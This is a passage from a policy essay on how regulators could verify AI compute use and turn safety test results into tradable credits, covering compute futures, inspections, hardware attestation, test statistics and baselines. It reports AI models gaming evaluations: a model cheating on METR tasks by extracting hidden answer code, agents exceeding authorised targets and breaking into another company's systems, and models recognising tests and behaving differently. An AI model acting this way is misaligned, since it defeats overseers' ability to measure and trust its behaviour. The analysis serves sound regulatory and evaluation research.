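CME needed separate contracts for the H100 and the B200 because, as Al Bayan's *بورصة شيكاغو تدرج قدرات الحوسبة في المشتقات المالية* explains, an hour on one is no substitute for an hour on the other. The article gives Silicon Data's hourly rents as \$2.77 for the H100 and \$5.86 for the B200, a ratio of 2.1, which is a little less than the ratio of their 16-bit speeds. But a regulator could not safely use spending to measure compute. The rent of an H100 fell from \$8 an hour in early 2024 to less than \$2 in late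 2025, so a company could have cut its bill by three-quarters without doing any less computing.

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) doubts that compute is ready for derivatives contracts. In its *Request for Comment on the Listing of Compute Derivatives Contracts* (August 2026), it said compute may lack fungibility, standardisation and sufficient liquidity. Fungible units are interchangeable, like barrels of the same grade of oil, and a liquid market has enough trade that one deal hardly moves the price. Companies mostly rent compute through private deals, whose prices vary greatly with the provider, region and terms. A few large providers may also be able to influence the price. The CFTC asked whether anyone had ever audited the transaction data, and whether a contract should depend on data that it "may not be able to observe, verify, or surveil". A regulator of compute permits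 would have to ask the same questions about usage logs.

The CFTC received more than 100 responses to its consultation on compute derivatives, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026). Outside the consultation, Kelly Littlepage told Axios that compute "fails every measure of being a commodity", as Finance Magnates' *CFTC Plans AI Compute Derivatives Consultation as CME Targets October 5* reports. Littlepage founded OneChronos, which wants approval for a marketplace built around the differences between orders, so his firm would benefit if regulators agreed with him.

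CME missed its 5 October launch date for compute futures. The CFTC had extended its review by 45 days because the contracts raised novel or complex issues (정, 2026, *엔비디아 GPU도 원유처럼 선물거래⋯美 당국, 출시 연기*). On 4 November, CME agreed to another 60 days, on condition that no other regulated exchange listed a similar contract in the meantime. Trading will therefore start in early 2027 at the soonest, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 (2026, *华尔街AI算力期货梦再受挫！美国监管机构推迟批准，首批交易至少等到2027年*). CME had already complained about unequal treatment because the prediction market Kalshi was offering a similar product (Bautzer, 2026, *CFTC accused of ‘double standards’ on compute futures*).

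A European exchange moved first. On 3 December, Compute Desk (2026) announced that futures based on its rental indexes for four Nvidia chips were available to professional traders on an exchange regulated in Cyprus. The company's founder, Andrawes Bahou, had warned the CFTC that indexes based on short-term rentals would probably attract manipulation, because a small sum could move the price. Compute Desk sells indexes based on large, reserved contracts, so the warning also served its business. But Tomasz Piskorski, a finance professor at Columbia, raised a similar concern in 金融界, saying that related companies could trade with each other to create an impression of demand. Billing records have the same weakness, because an invoice between two companies with the same owner is poor evidence that any computing took place.

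These difficulties apply only partly to permits. A futures price has to reflect everything that makes one rented hour more valuable than another, and *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) rates cloud companies on factors including networking, storage, monitoring and support. A regulator counting GPU-hours can ignore the quality of customer support. It can also impose a conversion rate between chips, whereas a futures exchange needs traders to accept one. But permits require proof of how many hours a particular company used, which the futures market does not.

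S&P Global Energy, which publishes prices for oil and electricity, now assesses rental prices for four Nvidia chips per GPU-hour and per million output tokens (the pieces of words a language model produces). Tokens are closer to useful work than hours are, but the number a chip produces per hour depends heavily on the model, so tokens would be a poor unit for comparing developers.

A price index can be perfectly accurate without showing who used the compute or what for. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* reports that an index of B300 rents, published by the start-up Liquid Compute, fell by 7% in November 2026. The firm's co-founder, Ronit Jain, said Asian data centres were looking for American customers after new export restrictions threatened their Chinese business, but he declined to name the sellers or the buyers, and a permit regulator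 would need those names.

### Bills, inspections and electricity meters

Billing records are the most developed check. They show which account rented which chips and for how long, but the verifier has to trust the cloud company. This trust is reasonable when the company is independent of the developer and gets paid by the hour, but less so when it has invested in the developer.

If the developer owns its data centre and so has no cloud bills, the verifier can visit and count the chips to set an upper limit on use. If inspectors find 12,000 H100s, the developer can't have used more than $12{,}000 \times 8{,}760$, or about 105 million, GPU-hours in that building in a year. Inspectors couldn't tell from this count whether a developer that reported 90 million hours had actually used 100 million. They also have to know which buildings to visit and arrive before any chips are removed.

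Electricity readings narrow the range somewhat. Assume that a working chip, with its share of servers and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and an idle one draws 0.4. If the 12,000 chips worked for 90 million hours and stood idle for the remaining 15 million, the data centre used about 132 gigawatt-hours, compared with about 142 if they worked for 100 million hours. Any commercial meter would show the difference. But a chip's power varies with the task. If working chips drew only 1.3 kilowatts, 100 million hours of work would also use 132 gigawatt-hours, so a 7% error in the assumed power would hide 10 million GPU-hours. The verifier would have to measure the power of typical jobs on the site before it could rely on the annual total.

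Counting equipment and reading meters requires no new technology, and inspectors already do both in many industries. But no international organisation has the right to enter AI data centres and inspect them as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects nuclear sites. Malaysia has announced that its data centres will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This would give inspectors two independent figures to compare, provided someone checks the disclosures.

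### Finding out who the customer is

A bill shows the name on the account, which may belong to a subsidiary or an intermediary. The United States has recently tried to look beyond the account name. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which controls exports, had restricted sales of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but these companies could apparently still rent the same chips in other countries, as National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains. A new rule on such rentals took effect on 19 November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

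The rule requires a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre that will give certain customers access to more than 12 million TPP. These customers are those whose headquarters or ultimate parent company is in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Vanguard USA puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. It would take only about 333 B200s, based on the specifications above.

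Suppliers must ask whether the data centre serves any such customers. They should treat a refusal or inability to answer as a warning sign, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule also covers data centres that train models for a restricted customer, so the customer can't avoid it by paying someone else to do the training.

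A permit scheme could borrow this method of tracing compute to the company that ultimately benefits. The method relies on providers to ask questions and on customers to answer truthfully, and in December 2026 the rule was too new to show how often they would. The rule also measures capacity rather than use. The 750 H100s would have the same TPP whether they ran at 40% utilisation, performing about $9 \times 10^{24}$ operations in a year, or sat idle. A regulator that charged for actual use would therefore still need the logs.

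### Chip registers and hardware attestation

A chip register would record the serial number and owner of every advanced chip, much as governments register cars. Inspectors could use it to see how many chips they should find at each site, which would help them expose hidden data centres. The regulator would have to trust manufacturers to report every sale and owners to report every resale, loss and scrapped chip. Manufacturers' sales records and export licences already contain some of this information. But the Business Times article also mentions allegations that a Singapore company smuggled Nvidia chips into China. If the allegations are true, any paperwork that gave a lawful destination for the chips was wrong, and only a physical check or a signal from the chip could have corrected it.

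Hardware attestation provides one such signal. The chip signs a statement about its identity and the software it is running, using a secret key that the manufacturer built in. The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's records. Nvidia has offered this feature since the H100, mainly for customers who want assurance that a cloud company can't read their data.

An attestation can show that a genuine chip is running approved software, but it includes a count of operations only if that software keeps one, and on-chip metering is not yet good enough for regulators. Commercial attestation is also meant to protect cloud customers from the company running the machine, whereas a regulator has to worry about the developer that owns the machine and can take it apart. In 2025, university researchers used an attack called TEE.fail to show that someone with physical access could extract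 signing keys from protected server processors. The stolen keys also undermined the attestation of Nvidia chips attached to those processors. The verifier therefore has to trust the manufacturer's keys and the physical security of the building, so inspections are still needed.

### Repeating parts of a training run

A verifier could also check the training itself. Yonadav Shavit proposed in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) that chips should keep a record of occasional snapshots of the model during training. The developer would later provide a transcript of the run, and the verifier would repeat some segments between snapshots on chips it trusts. If a repeated segment produces nearly the same snapshot, it is probably genuine; otherwise, the developer has misreported the data, the method or the amount of compute.

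The verifier needs to repeat only a small sample. If a fraction $f$ of the segments is false and the verifier picks $n$ at random, it has a probability of

$$1 - (1-f)^n$$

of picking at least one false segment. With 5% of the segments false, a sample of 60 gives a probability of about 95%. In a run with 10,000 segments, this would mean repeating only 0.6% of the training.

The calculation assumes that the verifier recognises a false segment when it picks one. Chips don't always produce exactly the same result, so the verifier has to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer can try to keep a false segment within that margin. Fang and colleagues found in *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) that developers could forge some earlier proofs of this kind. The developer would also have to trust the verifier with the training data and the model.

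A verifier also cannot use a genuine transcript of one run to detect a second run on chips that the developer never reported, so Shavit combines transcripts with chip inspections and monitoring of who owns the chips. Proofs about training remain a research idea, but a verifier could use bills, chip counts and meters now. With these, it could probably confirm the GPU-hours of a known data centre to within several per cent, but it would be far less confident about the FLOPs or the absence of other data centres.

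### Which computing belongs in the count

Even with good meters, a rule has to specify which computing to add together. The American rule counts capacity across "linked data centers", and Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) points out that a company therefore can't necessarily assess its sites separately. If sites were always assessed separately, a customer could rent 11 million TPP at each of two sites and stay below the threshold at both. The total is simple to calculate if one company owns both sites, but if two competitors own them, neither may know about the other's contract, and only a regulator that receives reports from both can find the total.

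Countries may also count the same computing differently. Suppose a data centre in Malaysia rents chips to the Singapore subsidiary of a French developer. A government might assign the GPU-hours to Malaysia, where the chips are, or to France, where the parent company is. If both countries had caps, and Malaysia counted by chip location while France counted by parent company, the developer would need two permits for each GPU-hour. If Malaysia counted by parent company and France by chip location, it would need none. Governments could avoid this by agreeing to count GPU-hours toward the cap of the parent company's country and using reports from the data centre's country only as a check.

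The boundary between training and inference is harder to settle by agreement, because some work is both. In reinforcement learning, a developer has a model answer many questions, scores the answers, and adjusts the model to make good answers more likely. Producing the answers is inference and can take up much of the computing, but its purpose is to train the model. A developer would want to call this work inference under a cap on training, but training under Bornstein and Bedi's cap on inference for customers. The rules should classify such work by its purpose, which the verifier could check by tracing whether the answers went to customers or back into training.

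Including the computing used to generate synthetic data, which is model output used for training, can raise the reported total severalfold. A model uses about two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers set in training) to produce one token, and about six to learn from one. Suppose a model with a trillion parameters writes a trillion tokens, which a developer then uses to train a model with 100 billion parameters. Writing the tokens takes $2 \times 10^{24}$ operations and training the smaller model takes $0.6 \times 10^{24}$. A rule that counted only the smaller model's training would miss more than three-quarters of the computing. The preamble to the EU's AI Act includes synthetic data generation in training compute, but it can't give a verifier access to the logs if another company generated the data.

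When a developer distills a model, meaning it trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one's answers, the regulator must decide whether the smaller model's compute total includes the larger model's training. If that training took $10^{26}$ operations and the developer distilled ten smaller models from the larger model, including the full amount in each total would count the same computing ten times. Under a plain cap on total compute, it is correct to count only the distillation, since the large run has already used its permits. This method fails when the regulator also treats the number of operations as a sign of how dangerous a model is, because a small model would have a low count even if it had acquired many of the large model's abilities.

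### Why an exact count says little about danger

Compute is at best an indirect sign of danger. Two training runs that use the same number of GPU-hours can produce models as different as a translation program and a model that designs proteins. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by connecting it to other software or letting it work longer on each question, neither of which changes the compute in its training record.

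Better training methods weaken the connection further. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024) that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. If that pace continued, matching a model that needs $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.25 \times 10^{25}$ in two years. A regulator with a threshold of $10^{26}$ operations would then miss a model as capable as those it meant to control, even if every log and meter were accurate.

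The regulator could keep lowering the threshold, but the rules would reach more and more small companies and universities, many of them with harmless models. It could instead multiply each developer's FLOPs by an estimate of how much training methods have improved. The study's 95% confidence interval for the halving time runs from about 5 to 14 months, so the improvement over two years could be anywhere from 3-fold to 28-fold. A verifier that had measured the FLOPs to within 6% would have to multiply them by a factor that might be several times too high or too low. Like a baseline, the adjusted count would depend on an estimate that no inspection of the developer could confirm.

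## Turning a safety result into a tradable number

A safety credit needs a number for how unlikely a developer's systems are to cause harm. No one can measure this directly, so the standard-setter would have to choose a measurable proxy.

### What a safety credit could count

The simplest credit would count completed procedures. A developer might earn one for each outside security test it commissions, or for each month staff monitor its model around the clock. A verifier can check contracts and reports and interview people to confirm that the work took place. But the developer would earn the same credit whether or not it fixed the problems the testers found.

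A test score describes the model more directly. A laboratory could give the model 1,000 dangerous requests and count the harmful answers, and a second laboratory using the same settings should get a similar count. But the score covers only those requests, and people who try harder may get harmful answers with other requests.

Credits for incidents avoided would be tied even more closely to actual harm, but they would need a baseline of expected incidents. The certifier's count of actual incidents would also depend on how hard anyone looked for them. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking of any trial that found no side effects how thorough the detection methods were, how many patients the researchers studied, and for how long. A developer that barely monitored its model would report few incidents and could earn more credits than a careful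 one.

The public ultimately wants a lower risk of disaster, for example a 0.1% chance each year instead of 0.2%. Estimating that risk means combining test results with guesses about attackers and future use, and two honest experts could easily differ tenfold. Experience would hardly settle whether the risk is 0.2% or 0.1%, because the probability of a year without a disaster is 99.8% in the first case and 99.9% in the second.

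The measures that are easiest to verify are therefore the least direct measures of harm. *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency (NTIA), quotes a definition of certification as an independent body's statement that a system has met "some pre-established criteria". Procedures and test scores can serve as such criteria. An estimate of disaster risk is closer to an expert opinion, which a verifier can review but can't confirm.

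### What a clean test proves

Suppose a model gives no harmful answers in $n$ trials. If its true failure rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, meaning that the result of one doesn't affect the chance of failure in another, the probability of this clean result is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which a clean result would have a probability of only 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

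Doctors know this as the rule of three. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it when they read that an operation had caused no complications. Drug regulators require it, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

By this rule, 1,000 clean trials support a claim that the model fails at most 0.3% of the time. A claim of at most 1 failure in 100,000 needs about 300,000 clean trials. Even at that rate, a chatbot answering 10 million requests a day would fail 100 times a day.

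The rarer a harm is, the more trials a safety test needs to detect it. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, examined eight sets of safety tests and found them adequate for common harms but several orders of magnitude too small for rare, catastrophic ones. A tester needs only 299 prompts to keep the chance of passing a model with a 1% failure rate below 5%, and AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520. But for failure rates below about 1.4 in 100,000, even 100,000 trials without a failure can't halve the odds that a model has a given rate rather than half that rate. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is this rare, because nobody has reliable figures.

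A credit requires more evidence than a safety claim, because it rewards an improvement. Suppose a developer claims to have cut its model's failure rate from 0.1% to 0.05%. In a test of 4,600 trials, a model at the old rate has about a 1% chance of having no failures, and a model at the new rate has about a 10% chance. A result with no failures is therefore good evidence of improvement, but a developer that had improved its model would still be denied the credit about nine times in ten. A fairer test would use 20,000 trials and allow up to 12 failures. The improved model would then pass 79% of the time and the old one 4%.

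The tester also has to fix the number of trials in advance. A model that fails 0.3% of the time has a 5% chance of completing 1,000 trials without a failure. If the model does fail a trial, the developer can make a trivial change, call the result a new version and start again. After 14 attempts, the developer has a 51% chance of at least one clean result to show the verifier. Failed attempts take less testing, because the developer can stop each one at the first failure. To prevent this, the standard-setter could make developers register every test before it begins.

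*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for estimating the chance that the next session with a model will reveal a kind of failure not yet seen. The classic estimate divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of sessions. If 1,000 sessions include 12 kinds of failure that each occurred once, the chance of a new kind in the next session is about 1.2%. Li and colleagues calculate an upper bound on this chance after every session. The bound stays valid however often the tester checks it, so the developer can stop testing as soon as it is low enough. A certifier would find this useful because developers can often fix the failures they know about. But the sessions must resemble those the model will have after release, or differ from them in a way the tester knows.

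### Attackers do not take independent samples

An attacker chooses each attempt after studying the previous one, so 999 refusals are poor evidence about the thousandth request. Once an attempt succeeds, the attacker can publish the method. The same model may then go from failing on 1 in 100,000 requests to failing nearly every time someone copies the method.

Careless test design can also make trials dependent. Suppose a laboratory creates 300,000 prompts by having software reword each of 1,000 ideas 300 times. If the model responds the same way to every version of an idea, the laboratory effectively has 1,000 independent trials, and the upper bound is 0.3% instead of 0.001%.

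The way a model is used can also change. A company may test a model as a chatbot and later connect it to customers' email and bank accounts, where the same mistake does more damage. NTIA cites a comment warning that audits before release may miss how a system behaves afterwards.

Skilled human testers can provide much more evidence per attempt than a fixed list of prompts. Kaur illustrates this with a team that would break an unsafe model 90% of the time and a safe one 10% of the time. If the team fails to break a model, the odds that the model is safe rise ninefold. A fixed list would need about 4,400 clean trials to provide as much evidence that a model's failure rate was 0.05% rather than 0.1%. But if the team would also break safe models 90% of the time, its failure would provide no evidence. The certifier would therefore need to know the team's success rate against safe models, which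 is hard to measure without models that everyone agrees are safe.

### One model, several scores

In 2026, testers published very different figures for the same AI models, depending on how they ran and scored the tests. These were capability tests, but anyone who issues safety credits would face similar choices.

In June, the testing organisation METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the time horizon in three ways.

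| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Outside the test's reliable range |

METR didn't consider any of these figures robust. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five of the 228 tasks take 16 hours or more, so a few results can decide a high score. How to count cheating also depends on what the score is for. A company that wants working software should count it as failure, but a regulator worried about what a model could do if it ignored its instructions may regard a clever cheat as evidence of ability.

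In September, the foundation ARC Prize published two scores for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features designed by OpenAI. With the standard harness, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and condensed long conversations. At the same maximum reasoning setting, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%, so most of the gap came from the harness.

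Both scores are legitimate. The standard-harness score allows a fair comparison between companies, and the other shows how well a model does with its own company's tools. OpenAI had already argued for the second approach in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). But people soon mixed the two up. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* admits that the outlet, like many others, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's standard-harness score of 7.8%.

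ARC Prize now reports both scores with labels, but a credit scheme would have to decide which one earns money. In a test of dangerous abilities, the developer would prefer the lower score. It could ask for the standard harness and truthfully call it the neutral choice, while attackers used the model with better tools.

The questions can be faulty too. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real software projects. In February, OpenAI audited 138 that one of its models often failed to solve. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these (about 82 problems, or 16% of the full set) had serious flaws, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. All the leading models that OpenAI checked could also recall details of some problems or solutions from their training.

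OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, on which the best models' pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It then audited that test too and withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that a partly automated review found 200 of the 731 tasks broken, while experienced engineers found 249. A separate audit, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, found 15% to 24% of tasks unsolvable. The two audits' figures are not fully comparable because OpenAI also counted tasks that accept incomplete solutions. The research firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped the test because some models copied answers from the projects' histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

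These cases involved tasks for which a computer could check the answers. A safety tester faces the same choices about scoring, tools and questions, and often also has to judge whether an answer is harmful. None of the cases shows that a particular safety score is wrong, or how large the error might be.

OpenAI also published a safety result for Astra, from a test it built after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The test measures whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra 0% of the time. This seems to be the kind of improvement that a credit should reward, but 0% in 100 independent trials is compatible with a true rate of 3%, and 0% in 1,000 trials with a rate of 0.3%. A certifier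 would also want to run the test itself, on tasks that OpenAI had not chosen.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better in a test than in ordinary use because it recognises the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness", and whether it changes behaviour is a separate question.

There is strong evidence that models can tell tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models transcripts of both and asked which were which. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation, and the newest model in each of the three companies' model families scored highest. The study measures what models can recognise when asked, which may be more than they notice on their own.

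Some models notice on their own that they are being tested. In 2025, the testing company Apollo Research found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the possibility of a test in up to a third of some runs. Models may also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found internal signals that distinguished tests from ordinary use in all six models it examined.

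The evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they recognise a test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) describes an Anthropic experiment that suppressed signs of evaluation awareness inside Claude Sonnet 4.5, after which the model became more likely to misbehave in some cases. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models behave much the same whether or not they say they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims based on benchmarks can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

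The possible error is large enough to matter for a credit. Suppose a model recognises 90% of the test questions and always behaves well on those. Only about 100 of 1,000 clean trials then provide evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the real failure rate is 3% rather than 0.3%. More trials of the same kind would lower both bounds, but the correct one would stay ten times as high. Tests can also overstate the failure rate, because a model may misbehave when it realises that its actions have no consequences.

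*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* mentions an outside evaluator that declined to give an alignment assessment (a judgement of whether a model's behaviour matches its developer's intentions) because the model seemed to recognise the test. A credit scheme should allow verifiers to decline for the same reason, and should issue no credits when they do.

### When the score earns money

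The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical relationships tend to break down once policymakers rely on them for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. A credit scheme would make the safety score a target and attach a market price to it.

The coding tests had no such price, yet their scores still became less informative. This could happen without cheating because the problems came from public software that developers also used as training data. If each additional point had earned money, developers would have had less reason to filter the test out of their training data. Models may also exploit a badly written test. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* found that models exploited flaws in their tasks slightly more often when they reasoned more, although the effect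 varied a lot between models.

A laboratory could try to keep its questions secret, but a developer that runs the model on its own computers can record them during the test. The laboratory would have to replace the questions regularly or run the model on machines that the developer doesn't control. Replacing the questions makes credits harder to calculate, because a better score may only mean that the new questions are easier. The laboratory would need to test the old model on the new questions before it could measure any improvement.

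A target can do damage even if developers report every score honestly. Suppose a developer spends \$5 million a year on teaching its model to refuse dangerous requests and \$5 million on protecting the model from theft. A new credit pays only for refusals, so the developer moves \$3 million from security to refusals. Its score rises and the verifier finds nothing wrong, but the model may be more dangerous overall, because it is easier to steal and a thief could remove the refusals. The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that strong rewards for measurable work can draw effort away from other work that matters just as much, so it is sometimes best to pay no bonus for the measurable work.

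### Can one developer's surplus offset another's deficit?

Trading assumes that units add up, as tonnes of carbon dioxide do when one factory's cut makes up for another's increase.

Small risks can add up in a similar way. If two developers each have a 0.2% chance of causing a disaster this year, and the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 0.4%. If one developer cuts its risk to 0.1% and the other lets its risk rise to 0.3%, the total is still about 0.4%. A trade that shifted risk this way would do no harm, as long as the two possible disasters were equally bad and the certifier knew the probabilities.

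In practice, the certifier would have test scores, and a ten-point improvement may be worth far more for a model with access to laboratory equipment than for one that writes advertisements. Even with a measured failure rate, the certifier must take account of the model's use. Halving a 1% failure rate prevents 5,000 failures in a million requests, compared with 500 for a 0.1% rate.

Offsetting works worst when attackers can choose between models. Suppose two developers each have a model that refuses 99% of attempts at a dangerous task. An attacker who makes 20 independent attempts on either model has an 18% chance of succeeding at least once. Now one developer raises its model's refusal rate to 99.9% and sells the surplus to the other, which lets its own model's rate fall to 98.1%. The average is still 99%, but an attacker who makes the same 20 attempts on the weaker model now has a 32% chance.

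A trade can also offset a known weakening of the buyer's safeguards with an improvement by the seller that may exist only in the test. If the possible failure is catastrophic and irreversible, cancelling the credits after discovering the mistake would be too late.

### The comparison with bank capital

Christoph answers objections to risk-weighted permits with his comparison to bank capital rules. Capital is the owners' money, which can absorb losses. In a simplified version of these rules, a bank needs capital equal to 8% of each loan's value times the loan's risk weight. A \$1 million company loan weighted at 100% requires \$80,000 of capital, and a mortgage of the same size weighted at 35% requires \$28,000. The weights are imperfect and banks try to game them, but Christoph concludes that "imperfect pricing still outperforms no pricing at all".

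The comparison answers the objection that regulators should never attach money to an uncertain estimate, but banks have much better data. If a bank expects 2% of its 10,000 mortgages to default, it should see about 200 defaults, and a regulator will notice if there are 600. No one has a comparable record of AI disasters to correct a risk multiplier with.

Capital also helps when a bank underestimates its losses, because it can still pay for some of them. A developer that spends \$80 million on permits, when it would have spent \$120 million under a correct multiplier, has no such reserve, because it has paid the money to the regulator or another developer. A refundable deposit would be closer to bank capital in this respect.

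A bank can't meet its capital requirement by buying a certificate that another bank has capital to spare. Each bank has to hold its own, because one bank's capital doesn't protect another's depositors. The banking rules are therefore a precedent for risk-weighted requirements, but not for trading safety surpluses between companies.

After the 2008 financial crisis, bank regulators supplemented risk weights with a minimum ratio of capital to total unweighted exposures, including loans. They later set a floor under the capital requirements that banks calculate with their own models. A permit scheme could copy the floor by never letting the multiplier fall below 1. With 1,000 permits and multipliers between 1 and 1.2, developers could use between 833 and 1,000 units of compute. A lenient evaluator might let an unsafe developer surrender too few permits, but could not raise total compute use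 above the 1,000-unit cap.

Whether imperfect pricing is better than no pricing therefore depends on the errors. It probably is if a multiplier only adds to a firm minimum, but it may not be if developers can use a favourable multiplier to train more or can sell the supposed safety to someone else.

### Safer ways to use a safety score

A certifier that can't measure small differences shouldn't reward them. It could give developers one of three grades, with multipliers of 1, 1.1 and 1.2, instead of a separate multiplier for every score. Most small errors would then leave the multiplier unchanged, but errors near a boundary would become more expensive. If a run needs 100 permits at \$1 million each, moving up one grade saves \$10 million, so a developer just below the boundary has a strong reason to argue or cheat. The certifier could reduce this problem by giving the better grade only when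 the whole confidence interval is above the boundary.

Under a confidence discount, the certifier would issue credits only for the improvement that the evidence supports. Suppose the baseline failure rate is 1% and the developer has no failures in its test. The certifier would subtract the 95% upper confidence bound on the developer's failure rate from the baseline, rather than the observed rate of zero.

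| Clean independent trials | Upper bound on failure rate | Improvement credited |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | None |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.7 percentage points |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 0.9 percentage points |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 0.99 percentage points |

This gives the developer a reason to pay for a longer test. But the rule must specify the formula. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes a certification method based on Hoeffding's inequality, a more general and more cautious bound. With no failures in 1,000 trials, it gives an upper bound of about 3.9%, so the developer would earn nothing and would need roughly 15,000 clean trials to earn its first credit. *Bounding the Black Box* notes that such caution may lead developers to abandon models that are safe enough, and that there is always some chance of certifying an unsafe one.

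A discount of this kind corrects only for the limited number of trials, not for a model that recognises the test or questions that miss the real danger. A certifier could deduct more for those problems, but the amount would be a judgement.

The most cautious option is a minimum safety requirement that developers can't trade, alongside plain compute permits. A developer that failed it could not buy a rival's surplus, and the regulator would have to raise the minimum as safeguards improved.

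For common failures, a few hundred or a few thousand trials can show whether a model meets such a minimum. For rare catastrophes, Kaur argues that if no feasible benchmark can supply the evidence, regulators should require other evidence instead of larger benchmarks. They could require strong protection against theft, limits on who may use the most dangerous abilities, and a tested way to shut the model down. A verifier can inspect each measure without estimating how many disasters it prevents.

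## Setting a baseline so that a credit stands for something extra

A credit scheme estimates how many failures a developer prevented by comparing the developer's failure count with a baseline, because even a perfect count doesn't show how many were prevented.

Suppose Alder, the invented chatbot company, can earn one credit for each serious incident it avoids. The standard-setter gives it a baseline of 10 incidents for the year, and the verifier correctly counts 6, so the registry issues four credits. But Alder had already planned to retire an old model that caused many of its problems, and 7 incidents would have occurred anyway. The scheme has issued four credits for one real improvement. If $B$ is the baseline, $R$ the recorded number and $N$ the number that would have occurred without the scheme, then

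$$B - R = \underbrace{(N - R)}_{\text{real improvement}} + \underbrace{(B - N)}_{\text{baseline error}}.$$

For Alder, this is $4 = 1 + 3$, but the verifier sees only the 4.

Luck can produce credits even when the baseline is right. If Alder averages 10 independent incidents a year and changes nothing, it will record 6 or fewer in about 13% of years. Because it earns credits in good years and loses none in bad ones, it will collect an average of 1.25 credits a year. The standard-setter could deduct Alder's bad years from its later credits, but this works only if Alder can't leave the scheme before the full deduction is made.

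### How voluntary entry adds bias

Suppose four firms would each have 10 incidents with or without the scheme. The standard-setter estimates their baselines at 8, 9, 11 and 12, so its errors average zero. If all four firms had to take part, and firms above their baselines had to buy credits, the three credits owed by the first two firms would cancel the three earned by the last two.

In a voluntary scheme, the firms with baselines of 8 and 9 stay out. The other two apply and receive three credits between them, although nothing has improved. Economists call this adverse selection. It can happen even when every firm is honest, because each only has to compare its baseline with its own forecast. A regulator that checked all four baselines and averaged the errors would find no bias.

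Voluntary entry also discourages useful work. The firm with a baseline of 8 might be able to prevent one incident cheaply, but it would still have 9 incidents and earn no credits. The standard-setter could stop the empty credits by lowering every baseline by 2, but that firm would then have to prevent five incidents to earn its first credit.

### What carbon credits reveal about baselines

Carbon projects have used baselines for about two decades, and researchers have since checked many of those baselines. *Systematic assessment of the achieved emission reductions of carbon crediting projects* (Probst, Toetzke and colleagues, 2024) combined 14 studies of 2,346 projects. The studies compared projects against similar land, households or companies outside the scheme, against the project's own past, or against values from the scientific literature. The projects had received 972 million credits,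 about a fifth of all credits ever issued, and some 812 million of them probably represented no real reduction in emissions.

| Project type | Share of credits that were real |
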